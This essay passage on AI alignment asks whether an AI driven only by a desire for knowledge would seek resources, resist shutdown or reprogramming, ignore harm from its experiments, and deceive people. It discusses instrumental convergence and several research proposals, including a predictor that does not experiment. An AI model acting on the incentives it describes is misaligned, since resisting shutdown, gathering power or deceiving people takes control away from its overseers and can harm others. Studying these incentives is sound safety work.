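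Even an AI that sought only truth would need instruments, energy and time, and it couldn't learn anything after it stopped running. Bostrom argued that some things, such as resources and continued existence, are useful for almost any final goal, an idea philosophers call *instrumental convergence*. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges arguments that use this idea to predict that AI systems will seek power. His caution is reasonable, since power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it regardless of the consequences. A program with an hour to find out whether a coin is fair would also gain nothing from a much larger energy supply.

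That reassurance depends on the question being small. Someone who wants to understand the universe can nearly always learn more with a larger telescope. Human scientists want to understand it too, but they also want to keep their friends and stay out of prison, and most would be horrified to hurt anyone to get a result. An agent that wanted only truth would have no such reasons to hold back. It would care about the harm an experiment did only if that harm made it harder to learn something else.

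The theory of knowledge-seeking agents supports the worry about survival. Ring and Orseau consider a world that can rewrite an agent's program, turning it into a simpleton that repeats one action forever. Their knowledge-seeker tries to prevent this, because a simpleton would stop learning. Unlike an agent that wants only to survive, it isn't satisfied by staying intact unless it keeps learning. Similarly, the agent that Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter described avoids traps it could never escape, and a permanent shutdown would be such a trap.

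Curious agents in video games have the same incentive on a small scale. When Mario dies, the game sends the agent back to a starting point that the agent has already learned to predict. An agent that seeks new experiences therefore has a reason to keep Mario alive, though it has no fear of death.

Schmidhuber set aside the possibility that curiosity could be harmful, but LawZero takes it seriously. Fornasiere and colleagues mention the old suspicion of scientists who care only about knowledge, such as Felix Hoenikker in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle*, who invents a substance that freezes the world's oceans. They accept that an experiment can be both informative and harmful. They therefore propose a system that neither performs experiments nor wants to. Such a predictor would have no use for a larger telescope and no reason of its own to resist shutdown.

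A truth-seeker might not tell the truth. An undercover reporter, for example, lies about her name for months to find out what a company is hiding. If a machine could learn more by deceiving the people around it, a pure desire for knowledge would give it a reason to do so. Honesty as Bengio and colleagues define it excludes this, because a predictor's answers must ignore their consequences, including any knowledge gained.
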